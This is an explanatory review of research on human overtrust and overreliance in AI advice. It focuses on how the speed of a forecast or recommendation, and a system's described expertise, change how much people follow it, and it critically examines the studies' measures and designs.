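# Overtrust in AI recommendations and the part played by response speed and reputation

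## What overtrust is and how it is measured

Overtrust in artificial intelligence is the belief that an AI system is more reliable at a task than it is. It matters most when people ask for something they could not easily work out alone, such as a diagnosis, a forecast or a legal citation. The answer itself does not show whether it is right, and checking it would take knowledge or time they lack. They instead rely on cues, which are observable features from which they infer accuracy, which they cannot observe directly. These cues include how quickly the system replied, what others say about it, and how well it handled a different question earlier.

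In 1997, the automation researchers Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished misuse, which is relying on a machine too much, from disuse, which is relying on it too little. Both failures persist. For *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) used three language models to sort 1,339 entries in a public database of AI incidents. The number of cases in which people relied on a system without adequate checking grew between 2015 and 2025 as AI spread, and these cases made up a sustained share of all reported incidents.

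### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, the belief that a system will give good advice, and researchers usually measure it by asking people for a rating. Reliance is the behaviour of following that advice, and researchers measure it from the choices people make. How much people trust a system often doesn't match how much they rely on it. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) describe trust as neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. For example, a hurried clerk may follow a system they think is mediocre, and a confident specialist may ignore one they think is good.

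*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a study in which participants' self-reported reliance on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they took its recommendation (r = 0.425), so self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. An experiment that collects only ratings therefore gives weak evidence about whether participants would follow the AI's recommendations, and even weaker evidence about whether they would follow wrong ones.

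Overreliance means following wrong advice, and its natural measure is the share of wrong recommendations that people accept. Underreliance means rejecting right advice. Both are behaviors, whereas overtrust is a belief, so measuring it requires comparing that belief with the system's actual performance. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) includes such a comparison for a statistical model that ranked the 50 US states by number of departing airline passengers. Participants who had not yet seen the model perform expected it to rank 30.4 states exactly right on average, but it ranked only 6 exactly right.

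People's beliefs about a system's accuracy can also change when its accuracy does not. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, kept a simulated system's accuracy constant throughout each of their experiments. People who reviewed its detection of objects in images thought it was getting worse, while those who reviewed its sorting of texts by topic thought it was getting better.

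### The usual experiment

Most studies of reliance use the judge-advisor system, in which a participant makes a first judgement alone, sees the advice, then gives a final judgement. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies with objective measures of whether people relied on AI appropriately, and 20 of them used this sequence. The first judgement shows what the person would have said without help. Researchers can instead show the question and the advice together. This is closer to how people use AI in practice, since few write down their own answer first, and it keeps participants from clinging to an initial guess. However, when someone gives the same answer as the system, researchers cannot tell whether the advice made any difference.

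The same difficulty affects part of the data even in the three-step design. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when a person's first judgement already matches the advice, their final judgement doesn't show whether they relied on it. Reliance can be measured only when the first judgement and the advice differ. On a question with two options, this can end in four ways: a person who was right can keep their answer or switch to the wrong one, and a person who was wrong can accept the correction or refuse it.

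Several measures come out of this set-up. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the advice. The switching rate, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls the switch fraction, counts only cases of initial disagreement and gives the share in which the person moved to the system's answer. For numerical estimates researchers use weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

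If someone guesses that a stranger weighs 143 pounds, is told "163" and settles on 153, their weight on advice is 0.5, because they moved halfway towards the advice. A value of 0 means that they ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it fully. When the advice comes from a single randomly chosen person, a weight of about 0.5 generally gives the most accurate estimates, but people move only 30–35% of the way on average, according to earlier work summarised in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019).

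None of these measures shows whether the advice was correct. To measure that, researchers have to separate cases by whether the system was right, and they do this in different ways. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, count the share of incorrect recommendations that people follow. Raees and Papangelis list a formula that instead divides the number of correct first judgements that people changed to wrong ones by the number of all initial disagreements. The results can differ widely. Suppose a system gives 30 wrong recommendations on two-option questions. On 10 of them, the user had already made the same mistake and keeps that answer. On the other 20, the user was right at first but switches to the system's answer 5 times. The user has accepted 15 of 30 wrong recommendations, or 50%. If the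 user also initially disagreed with 20 of the right recommendations, there were 40 disagreements in all, and the second formula gives 5 out of 40, or 12.5%. Comparing "overreliance" figures from different papers therefore requires checking their denominators first.

### Cue validity

How much people should rely on a cue depends on its validity, which is how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. For speed, we can measure this by comparing P(correct | fast), the share of fast answers that are right, with P(correct | slow), the share of slow answers that are right. If the two are equal, speed carries no information about accuracy. People may still respond to it. Some take a quick reply as a sign of competence, while others apply the effort heuristic, the rule of thumb that what took longer to make is better.

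If 70 of 100 answers are right, and half of the right ones and half of the wrong ones arrive fast, then the fast and slow groups each contain 35 right and 15 wrong answers. An answer is 70% likely to be right in either group, so its speed doesn't help the user judge whether it is right. A user who likes speed might still accept 90% of fast answers and 60% of slow ones. On average, that user would accept 52.5 of the 70 right answers (31.5 fast and 21 slow) and 22.5 of the 30 wrong ones (13.5 fast and 9 slow), which is 75% of each. Speed strongly affects which answers this user accepts, but not how well the user tells right answers from wrong ones. Someone who ignored speed and accepted 75% of answers at random would do just as well on average.

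The same habits produce different results if speed is correlated with accuracy. The table keeps the user's habits and the system's overall accuracy of 70% fixed, and changes only how the right answers are divided between the two groups of 50. Its last column assumes each question has two options, so a user who rejects the wrong answer chooses the right one.

| Fast answers that are right | Slow answers that are right | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Final decisions correct |
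|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 75% | 75% | 60% |
| 90% | 50% | 79% | 65% | 66% |
| 50% | 90% | 71% | 85% | 54% |

In every row, the user accepts 75 answers out of 100. A researcher who recorded only that total, or only the 30-point gap between fast and slow answers, could not tell the rows apart. In all three rows, the user would have done better by accepting every answer, which gives 70%.

Real cues can fail in the same way. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree (2026)* reports an experiment in which some participants saw a written explanation with the AI's advice. Explanations raised the rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in the other, but their effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with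 them, a difference that chance could easily explain. When a system is right more often than not, anything that makes people follow it more will tend to raise the rate of appropriate reliance, even if they get no better at spotting its errors.

### Why the amount of reliance does not settle the outcome

To get a perfect result, people must follow a system as often as it is right, but matching these rates guarantees very little. Jakubik and colleagues give the example of an AI that is right 66.7% of the time and a person who follows it 66.7% of the time. On two-option tasks, their joint accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which recommendations the person follows.

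For example, an AI might be right on 8 of 12 decisions, while a person follows 8 of its recommendations and overrides 4. If the person overrides the 4 wrong recommendations, all 12 final decisions are correct. If the person overrides 4 of the right ones, only 4 final decisions are correct, because the person has rejected 4 right recommendations and accepted all 4 wrong ones. A person who cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones, and so overrides at random, will average 55.6% correct.

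Schoeffer and colleagues work out the general case. Write p for the AI's accuracy and a for the share of its recommendations that the person follows, both as fractions. Their bounds then come to

lowest possible accuracy = |p + a − 1|

highest possible accuracy = 1 − |p − a|

and a person with no ability to discriminate can expect pa + (1 − p)(1 − a). For the speed-loving user, with p = 0.70 and a = 0.75, the range runs from 45% to 95%, and the expected figure is the 60% in the first row of the table. As long as the AI beats a coin toss, a person who cannot discriminate never does better on average than the AI alone. Their overrides remove more right answers than wrong ones.

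This also explains why researchers disagree about when reliance is excessive. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists several tests. Under one, reliance is excessive when people accept more of the advice than the system's accuracy warrants. The user in the example fails this test by accepting 75% of the advice from a system that is right 70% of the time. Under another, reliance is excessive when people accept wrong suggestions more often than right ones. The same user passes this test in the first two rows of the table and fails it in the third, although the user's habits are the same in all three.

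Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate two reasons people lose accuracy when using AI recommendations. They compare participants with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and chooses the better of the human's and the AI's recommendation each time. They then require this ideal decision-maker to follow the AI exactly as often as the participants did. The accuracy it loses under that constraint is the loss due to relying on the AI too much or too little. The rest of the gap between the ideal and the participants is due to poor discrimination, which means following the AI on the wrong occasions.

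Guo and colleagues applied this to a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal's team had suspected that explanations failed to help because people relied on the AI too much. People did rely on it more than was ideal, but the excess lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from poor discrimination. Guo and colleagues fitted their ideal decision-maker to the same data they judged it on, which inflates its measured performance, though a more cautious version led to the same conclusions. If the result holds elsewhere, advice to "trust AI less" would do little good by itself, and the cues people use to decide when to trust it deserve more attention.

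### Too much reliance and too little

Three terms recur in this literature. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it. Algorithm aversion is reluctance to use an algorithm even when it outperforms the human alternative. Algorithm appreciation is a preference for advice labeled as coming from an algorithm over the same advice from people. The experiments behind aversion and appreciation are compatible, although the two would contradict each other as general claims about human nature.

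Dietvorst and colleagues ran five studies. In the first, participants forecast how well business-school applicants had later performed, then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. Some had first watched the model make 15 forecasts and err on some of them. The model was more accurate than the human forecasters in all five studies, and 83% of the 741 participants who saw both perform saw the model do better. But people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Even among those who saw it do better, the drop was statistically significant in three of the four studies that allowed the comparison. Seeing a human make larger errors than the model did not reliably lower confidence in the human.

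In Logg and colleagues' first experiment, 202 people estimated a man's weight from a photograph. All of them received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Some were told that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from earlier participants. The average weight on advice was 0.45 when the advice was attributed to the algorithm and 0.30 when it was attributed to people. The preference for the algorithm was weaker when people had to choose between its estimate and their own, and among people who make forecasts for a living.

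Nobody in that experiment had seen the algorithm fail. Logg and colleagues note that participants in the aversion studies who had no experience of the model also chose it more often than they chose the human. Later writers have cited the aversion paper as evidence of a general distrust of algorithms, which it did not report. People seem to start out trusting algorithms and to lose trust sharply when they see them make mistakes. What people are told about an algorithm's accuracy and what they see of it can therefore have opposite effects on their trust.

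However, people can lower their opinion of a system and still overestimate it. In the airline study, participants who had watched the model still expected it to place 15 or 16 states exactly right, when it actually placed 6. They overtrusted the model but also relied on it too little, partly because reliance depends on how people compare the system with themselves. These participants expected to place about 9 states exactly right themselves, when people managed 2.2.

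Underreliance can come from overrating oneself or from a bad experience with the machine. Overreliance can come from lack of time, limited attention or output that looks competent. Language models add another cause because, as Ibrahim and colleagues observe, they can state fabricated content as fluently and confidently as fact. The participants who turned against the statistical model had seen its forecasts next to the true outcomes. A person who cannot check a chatbot's answers gets no such feedback and may keep trusting it despite repeated mistakes.

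## Forecasts delivered quickly or slowly

Users who never learn whether an answer was right can still see how long it took. Speed is therefore one of the few cues they have nearly every time they use a system, but its meaning is unclear. A quick answer might mean that the task was easy for the system, while a slow one might mean that the system did more work. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies of how people interpret the speed of a forecast, with 1,928 participants and 14,184 observations. Participants thought less of slow forecasts than fast ones when they came from an algorithm, but more of them when they came from a person.

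### The effort heuristic

In 2004 the psychologist Justin Kruger and three colleagues published the experiments that gave the effort heuristic its name. The heuristic is the tendency to judge work as better when it seems to have taken more time or effort. In one experiment, people judged two paintings by the same artist. Kruger's team told half the participants that the first painting took 4 hours and the second 26, and told the other half the reverse. People tended to prefer the painting they thought had taken longer, and to put a higher price on it. Participants who called themselves art experts relied on effort as much as novices did.

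In another of the experiments, people rated pictures of medieval armour, and the hours the blacksmith had supposedly worked influenced their ratings more when the picture was low-resolution. People seem to rely on effort as a sign of quality most when they cannot easily judge quality themselves. Someone reading a forecast is in that position because the event has not happened yet.

Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023), in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*, repeated two of the 2004 experiments on the heuristic. They found support for the painting result but not for a similar one about a poem, and a revised version of the poem experiment gave mixed results. People's inferences from effort also depend on their beliefs about the work. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, presented some participants with the idea that good art takes effort and others with the idea that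 it takes talent, and found that inferences from effort to quality were easily changed.

Efendić and colleagues also built on a 2014 paper by Kupor and others. People in those experiments viewed a decision more favorably when someone had considered it at length, but only if the decision was difficult. When it was easy, long thought generally made the decision look worse, though not always by a statistically significant amount. People seemed to want the amount of thinking to match the difficulty of the decision.

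Delay can also be a sign of doubt. In a 2013 study by Critcher and colleagues, participants read about two people who each found a wallet full of cash and kept it, one immediately and the other after hesitating. Participants judged the one who hesitated less dishonest because they took the hesitation as inner conflict. If people read a forecaster's delay the same way, they should trust slow forecasts less, whoever makes them.

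### Slow colleagues and slow algorithms

Studies 1 and 2 compared the two kinds of forecaster directly, with 304 and 302 participants from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. In Study 1, participants imagined they were admissions officers predicting how well students would do at university, and in Study 2 they imagined predicting sales for a consumer goods company. The imaginary employer required half of them to consult a colleague before each prediction, and the other half to consult a statistical algorithm called StatCast.

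Each participant considered forecasts for six students or products. Three forecasts were described as fast, with phrases such as "immediately", and three as slow, with phrases such as "after a long pause". In Study 1, participants never saw the forecasts themselves. In Study 2, each forecast they saw was a random number of boxes between 10 and 90. Participants rated how accurate they thought each forecast was, on a scale that the researchers converted to 1 to 7. They later rated how likely they would have been to use the fast and the slow forecasts as their own.

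In both studies, participants rated slow forecasts as more accurate than quick ones when they came from a colleague, but less accurate when they came from StatCast. Their willingness to use the forecasts followed the same pattern. The result for colleagues counts against the idea that people mainly take delay as a sign of doubt, since doubt should have made the slow colleague less convincing.

However, the effects were small. Efendić et al. expressed them in standard deviations, where by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Delay changed perceived accuracy by 0.25 and 0.15 for human colleagues, and by 0.11 and 0.14 in the opposite direction for the algorithm. In Study 1, the effect for the algorithm was barely statistically significant.

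### Effort and difficulty

Efendić and colleagues proposed that people take a long delay as a sign of effort, whether the forecaster is a person or an algorithm. They then consider whether the task needed that effort. Forecasting seems hard for a person, so effort makes the forecast look better. It seems easy for an algorithm, which only has to combine numbers, so extra effort should add nothing or even make the forecast look worse.

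Study 3 tested each part of this account using the sales scenario with 486 participants. Participants said whether predicting sales was easy or difficult for their forecaster. Among those whose forecaster was a colleague, 81% chose "difficult", while 79% of those whose forecaster was StatCast chose "easy". Participants also rated how much effort had gone into each forecast, and then how accurate it was.

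Participants rated the accuracy of a colleague's slow forecasts at 4.85 on average and the quick ones at 3.34. The algorithm, StatCast, averaged 4.69 when slow and 4.91 when quick. Delay therefore raised the colleague's average rating by about 1.5 points and lowered the algorithm's by about 0.2. Participants rated the algorithm higher overall, but only because of the quick forecasts. Among slow forecasts, they rated the colleague's slightly higher.

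Participants rated slow forecasts as having taken more effort, whether they came from a colleague or StatCast, which fits the first step of the explanation. The second step held for colleagues, since participants thought a colleague's forecast was more accurate when they saw more effort in it. For StatCast, perceived effort was unrelated to perceived accuracy.

This account explains why an algorithm gets no credit for taking its time, but not why it loses trust. If people regard an algorithm's effort as irrelevant, they should rate its slow and fast forecasts the same, but they rated the slow ones lower. Efendić and colleagues acknowledged this gap and suggested that people may take slowness as a sign of a bug, but they did not test this.

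The accuracy question in Study 3 may also have exaggerated the effect, because it mentioned the forecaster's "delayed" or "quick" response time and so hinted that speed should matter. The researchers pointed out that later studies without this wording gave similar results.

### Changing the difficulty of the task

In Study 4 the researchers set the difficulty of the forecast themselves. They ran two versions with 100 participants each, one about students' success and the other about how long employees would be absent from work. Participants learned either that there were nine or ten valid pieces of information about the person, which made the forecast easy, or that there were only one or two, which made it very difficult.

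For difficult forecasts, participants in both versions rated slow ones as more accurate than fast ones. For easy forecasts, they rated slow ones as less accurate in the version about students, and speed made no detectable difference in the version about absences. This is the best evidence in the paper that perceived difficulty determines whether people rate slow forecasts as more or less accurate.

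Efendić et al. had expected difficulty to matter more than who made the forecast. But even with difficulty fixed, participants rated human colleagues more favorably when they were slow, and did not do the same for the algorithm. Across easy and difficult tasks together, speed had no statistically significant effect on ratings of the algorithm in either version. One possible reason is that people assume any given forecast is harder for a person than for a machine, even when both have the same information.

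The amount of information behind a forecast had a far larger effect than speed. Knowing that a forecast rested on nine or ten facts instead of one or two changed accuracy ratings by 1.8 standard deviations in one version and 1.5 in the other, while the effects of speed within easy or difficult tasks never exceeded 0.35. Participants could respond to a cue obviously connected to accuracy when they had one.

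If difficulty does determine whether people prefer fast or slow answers, they should prefer slow answers from machines on tasks they consider hard for machines. The evidence from other studies is mixed. *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes an experiment in which a human, AI or robot partner took between 1 and 20 seconds to answer questions about recognising emotions. Longer waits lowered both trust and reliance. Many people would presumably consider reading emotions hard for a machine, so the theory predicts the opposite result for the AI and the robot.

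In *The Role of Response Time for Algorithm Aversion*, Lebedeva, Kornowicz and colleagues (2023) tested whether the effect of response time depends on how people approach a task. They gave 116 students estimation tasks with advice from an AI, and encouraged some to use logic and others to use intuition. They expected a long response time to reduce use of the advice on the logical tasks, as in the forecasting studies, and to increase it on the intuitive ones. On both, students used the advice more when response times were long. The quality of the advice cannot explain this, because the advice was always 10% above or below the true value, according to Lebedeva's dissertation, *Behavioural Aspects of Human-AI Interaction in Theory and Application*.

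That result makes it harder to generalise from the forecasting studies, because it went in the opposite direction on the tasks most like theirs. But the experiment varied only whether people approached a task with logic, not how hard they thought the task was for a machine. It therefore weakens the explanation based on difficulty but doesn't rule it out.

### Twelve slow forecasts in a row

Every participant in Studies 1 to 4 saw both fast and slow forecasts and so could compare them. When Efendić and colleagues looked only at the first forecast each person saw, speed still affected ratings of human colleagues but no longer affected ratings of the algorithm. People may have little idea how long an algorithm should take until they have something to compare it with.

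Study 5 therefore assigned each participant to only one speed. Its 236 participants, from the recruitment platform Prolific, rated 12 forecasts of the coming week's matches in the English Championship, the second tier of English football. The forecasts came from a real model run by the website FiveThirtyEight, though participants knew it as StatCast. Participants read either that every forecast had come quickly or that every one had come after a long delay.

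For the first match, average ratings of the forecast's quality were 4.77 in the fast group and 4.33 in the slow group. By the twelfth match, they were 4.74 and 3.96. The gap grew from 0.44 to 0.78 points, almost entirely because ratings in the slow group fell.

None of the matches had taken place, so participants had no evidence that the slow algorithm made mistakes. In the experiments on algorithm aversion, people lost confidence in a model after seeing it err, but here repeated delay was enough to lower participants' opinion of the algorithm. Study 5 was the only one of the seven studies that the researchers did not preregister, meaning they did not publicly record their plan for it in advance.

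### Choosing forecasts for money

The studies described so far collected only ratings and stated intentions, but Study 7 asked people to choose. It used another round of Championship matches and 200 participants, half from the UK and half from the US. For each match, a random draw decided whether StatCast's forecast appeared as fast or slow, and participants saw the response time in seconds. Fast forecasts took between 0.9 and 2.9 seconds, and slow ones took between 10.9 and 12.9.

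After rating all 12 forecasts, participants picked three to count towards a bonus of 5 pence for each one that came true. Of the 600 choices, 381 (63.5%) went to fast forecasts. The average participant picked 1.9 fast forecasts out of three, compared with about 1.5 expected if speed made no difference.

The researchers' statistical test treated all 600 choices as independent, although each person made three. The overall preference is large enough to pass a much stricter test that counts each person's three choices as one. The researchers also dropped a preregistered rule to exclude anyone who averaged more than 10 seconds per forecast, because it would have removed 98 of the 200 participants.

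Americans chose fast forecasts 67.6% of the time and Britons 59.3%. Speed also affected quality ratings more among Americans, who reported knowing less about the league. Efendić and colleagues concluded that people rely more on speed in unfamiliar domains. That fits the armour result, where effort mattered more when quality was hard to see. But two nationalities could differ in many ways besides their knowledge of English football, so comparing more and less knowledgeable people within each country would be more convincing.

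The table collects the average ratings from the studies that reported them, all on scales from 1 to 7.

| Study and forecaster | What participants rated | Fast | Slow | Slow minus fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 3, colleague | Accuracy | 3.34 | 4.85 | +1.51 |
| Study 3, algorithm | Accuracy | 4.91 | 4.69 | −0.22 |
| Study 5, algorithm | Accuracy and persuasiveness | 4.68 | 4.06 | −0.62 |
| Study 7, algorithm | Accuracy and persuasiveness | 4.84 | 4.05 | −0.79 |
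| Study 6, algorithm | Likelihood of asking a colleague instead | 3.48 | 3.90 | +0.42 |

Speed had a larger effect for algorithms in the football studies than in the sales study, but the effect was still much smaller than for colleagues in Study 3. Study 6 has the opposite sign in the table because a higher rating in that study meant less reliance on the algorithm.

### Does speed breed overtrust?

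These results could reflect a penalty for slowness rather than a bonus for speed, so they don't establish that people trust fast algorithms too much. Only Study 6 can separate the two effects. It used the sales scenario and asked 200 people how likely they were, given StatCast's response time, to disregard its forecast and consult a colleague instead. They were more inclined to do so after a slow forecast (3.90) than after a fast one (3.48), although both averages fell below the middle of the scale.

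The researchers also recruited 50 people who received no information about speed. Their average was 3.54, close to the figure for fast forecasts. Efendić and colleagues inferred that the effect came from slow forecasts. In their interpretation, people expect an algorithm to be quick, so they judge it less favorably when it is slow but no more favorably when it is fast. The steady ratings of the fast group in Study 5 are consistent with this.

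A penalty for slowness is a better guess than a bonus for speed, but a group of 50 is too small for Study 6 to establish it. Based on the spread of the answers, the comparison between fast forecasts and no information has a margin of error of about 0.6 points in either direction. The true bonus for speed could therefore be zero or as large as the whole 0.42-point gap between fast and slow forecasts. The 0.36-point difference between slow forecasts and no information could also be due to chance.

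None of the seven studies could have detected overtrust, because a rating such as 4.84 out of 7 cannot be converted into a success rate and compared with the forecasts' actual accuracy. Study 1 contained no forecasts, and those in Study 2 were random numbers about imaginary products. The football forecasts had outcomes, but Efendić and colleagues did not report whether the ones participants chose came true more or less often than the rest.

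The football forecasts in Study 7 were made to look fast or slow at random, so speed did not indicate which were more likely to be correct. Choosing by speed was no worse than choosing at random, but it could still lead to fewer correct picks if people ignored a better cue. Suppose that six of the 12 matches were one-sided and six were close, and that the model correctly forecast 60% of the one-sided matches and 40% of the close ones. Someone who picked three one-sided matches would expect 1.8 correct forecasts, while someone who picked three matches by speed alone would expect 1.5.

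The more direct danger in these results is underreliance. Statistical models often forecast better than people, so someone who ignores a slow forecast and asks a colleague instead may get a worse one. The delay may have nothing to do with the forecast's quality, since a busy server could cause it.

The studies are also limited in what they can show about real waiting, because participants only read about the delay, as a phrase in the first six studies and as a number in Study 7. Reading "after an extended period of time" draws attention to a delay that a person at a screen might hardly notice, and it leaves out the boredom and irritation of waiting. People who do wait sometimes react in the opposite way. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) found that chatbot users took slower responses as a sign of deliberation. In a 2019 experiment by Park and colleagues,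 which varied both speed and accuracy, people relied more on an accurate algorithm when it was slow.

Even in forecasting research, a small change in how the forecaster was described could reverse the effect. In a supplementary experiment, Efendić and colleagues varied the forecaster's described expertise. When they described it as average, participants rated slow forecasts as more accurate than fast ones, whether they came from the algorithm or the human. When they described it as expert, speed had no effect, possibly because ratings were already near the top of the scale. The result for the average algorithm makes "people distrust slow algorithms" too broad a summary of the team's own data, though it might fit the difficulty account if people assume that forecasting is hard for a mediocre algorithm.

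In *A system's response time and its psychological consequences*, an article for Maastricht University, Efendić suggested that managers could adjust the response time of forecasting systems so that staff trust them more. This could improve decisions where a system is reliably better than its users and they reject its advice for being slow. But the adjustment would apply to wrong forecasts as well as right ones, and wouldn't help staff tell them apart. Managers would also need to know how their staff interpret delay, because a faster reply could lower trust if staff consider the algorithm average or the task hard for it.

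## Slow advice from good and bad algorithms

Delay could change how much people rely on a system, or how well they tell its good advice from its bad advice. The forecasting studies could not detect the second effect because the researchers did not compare accurate forecasts with inaccurate ones. To detect it, researchers have to vary speed and accuracy independently, so that people receive both good and bad advice at each speed.

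In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) varied both the speed and the quality of an algorithm's advice. They questioned the usual assumption in interface design that a faster response is always better. Speed makes sense for a word processor, where the aim is to keep the user satisfied. But when an algorithm helps someone decide whether to consider a prisoner for parole, a slower response might be worth the annoyance if it helps that person judge the algorithm's advice better.

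### What people did with slow advice

*Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (Park, 2020) describes a series of online and in-person studies in which participants made estimates in simple visual recognition tasks and received advice from an algorithm. Each participant experienced only one version of the algorithm, so none could compare a fast version with a slow one. When responses were slower, participants followed good algorithms more and bad algorithms somewhat less.

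Suppose that people follow a good algorithm 60% of the time and a bad one 40% of the time when both respond quickly. If delay raised both figures by 10 points, people would rely more on algorithms in general, but the gap between good and bad would stay at 20 points. If delay instead raised the figure for the good algorithm to 70% and lowered the figure for the bad one to 35%, the gap would grow to 35 points. Park and colleagues found that delay increased reliance on the good algorithm and reduced reliance on the bad one, so they concluded that slowness helps people assess accuracy.

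However, people who follow a good algorithm more often will usually make better decisions, even if they get no better at spotting its mistakes. They will also accept more of its wrong answers. Comparing good and bad algorithms therefore doesn't show that delay helps people reject the occasional error of a system that is usually right.

Park also interviewed participants in the in-person study about the wait. They often used it to think about the task, how they had made their own estimate and how the algorithm made its own. They then compared and reconsidered the two processes. The interviews are good evidence that people thought while they waited, but weaker evidence that thinking caused them to follow good algorithms more, since people often misjudge what influenced their decisions.

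### Signal or thinking time

The interviews suggest that delay works by giving people time to think. The other main possibility is that people infer something about the system from its slowness, such as that it is working hard or has a fault. Most experiments with real waiting do not separate the two, because a user who waits for a slow system also gets time to think.

In the forecasting studies by Efendić and colleagues, slowness generally lowered trust in algorithms. These studies came close to isolating the effect of slowness as a signal, because participants only read about the delay and so gained no extra time to think. If real waiting raises reliance on good algorithms, thinking time might explain the difference. But real waiting lowered reliance in the experiment on recognising emotions.

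Park's results also favor the thinking-time explanation, because slower responses led people to follow good algorithms more and bad ones less. Someone who has used the wait to examine the picture again is better placed to notice that an estimate looks wrong. If people had simply taken slowness as a sign of quality, they should have followed bad algorithms more too.

A delay that acts as a signal about the algorithm could still produce the same pattern if people also judge the answer itself. Someone who thinks a slow algorithm has worked hard may expect a better answer from it, and lose more confidence when the answer looks implausible. Researchers could test this by telling some participants that a busy network caused the delay. This would remove most of the signal about the algorithm but still give participants time to think.

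If the benefit comes from thinking time, it should depend on whether users can use that time to assess the advice. Anyone can look at a picture again and form a rough estimate, but a person waiting for a legal citation may have no way to judge whether the case exists. Park's results therefore apply most clearly to tasks that people can partly check themselves, and less clearly to situations where overtrust is hardest to correct.

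The 116 students in *The Role of Response Time for Algorithm Aversion* also used advice more when the AI took longer, on both the intuitive and the logical tasks. Extra time to think could explain this, since students could have used the wait on either type of task. But if it does, one might expect a larger effect on the intuitive tasks, where people would otherwise deliberate least.

The experiment also cannot show whether the students became better at judging advice, because the advice was always 10% off. Following it more would help a student whose own estimate was 30% off and hurt one whose estimate was 2% off. There was no clearly bad advice to reject, so greater reliance could reflect either better judgement or less caution. Aversion also differed between task topics when students were thinking fast.

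There is little evidence from everyday chatbot use that people take slowness as a sign of quality. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied a French government website where visitors ask two anonymous chatbots a question and vote for the better answer. Heavy demand on the chatbots' providers sometimes slowed the answers. Across 324,029 conversations, answers that took longer than usual for their length did not win detectably more votes, and the data rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points for each doubling of the wait.

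A visitor who waits for one answer can use the time to think about both, so an advantage for the slower answer would probably have come from slowness as a signal. But these visitors voted for the answer they preferred, which does not show whether they would have acted on it. Positive and negative reactions to slowness could also have cancelled out.

### A fast assistant and a more accurate slow one

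Slower systems are often more accurate in practice, since doing more work may take longer and lead to fewer mistakes. Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, compared a fast assistant with a slow, more accurate one and measured how people performed when each was wrong.

Seventeen people wore virtual reality headsets that showed the view from a drone flying over a dimly lit landscape. An aiming mark appeared over each object as it came into view, and participants pressed a button to classify the object as a target or a non-target. The mark turned red if the AI classified the object as a target and blue if it did not. Participants knew that the AI could be wrong and that the final judgement was theirs. They had 2.5 seconds to respond.

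The fast assistant gave its classification immediately and was right 78% of the time. The slow one took roughly 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90% of the time. Participants were more accurate with the slow assistant, especially when it was wrong.

| | Fast assistant | Slow assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's accuracy | 78% | 90% |
| Participants' accuracy when it was right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
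| Participants' accuracy when it was wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |

Each object had only two possible classifications, so a participant who answered incorrectly when the assistant was wrong must have matched its answer. On that basis, participants accepted about 50% of the fast assistant's wrong classifications and 39% of the slow one's. The true figures could be lower if the errors include responses that came too late to count.

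Baker and colleagues attribute the difference to timing. In their account, immediate advice led people to comply before they had looked properly. When advice was delayed, people had already formed their own impression, and they hesitated if the advice conflicted with it. The delay made the task more like the judge-advisor system.

The experiment cannot separate the effect of speed from that of accuracy, because the slow assistant was always the more accurate one. The difference in accuracy does not obviously explain the result, since people who notice that an assistant is usually right should accept more of its mistakes, and these participants accepted fewer. But the two assistants may have made mistakes on different objects. With 150 objects per assistant, the fast one would have made about 33 mistakes and the slow one about 15, so a few unusually easy or hard objects could have affected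 the comparison.

The delay gave people time to think, but it also left them less time to consider the advice once they saw it. Some participants may have pressed the button before the slow assistant's colour appeared, and so decided without its advice. A lower rate of overreliance could therefore mean that the advice arrived too late to influence some decisions. That alone would not explain why participants also did slightly better when the slow assistant was right, but that difference was only 3.2 points among 17 people.

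A more basic problem is that Baker and colleagues describe the experiment's design in two incompatible ways. In one passage, visibility is poor in all six blocks of trials and only the assistant changes between them. In another, the blocks alternate between low and high workload in the same order for every participant. If workload also differed between the two assistants, it could account for some or all of the results.

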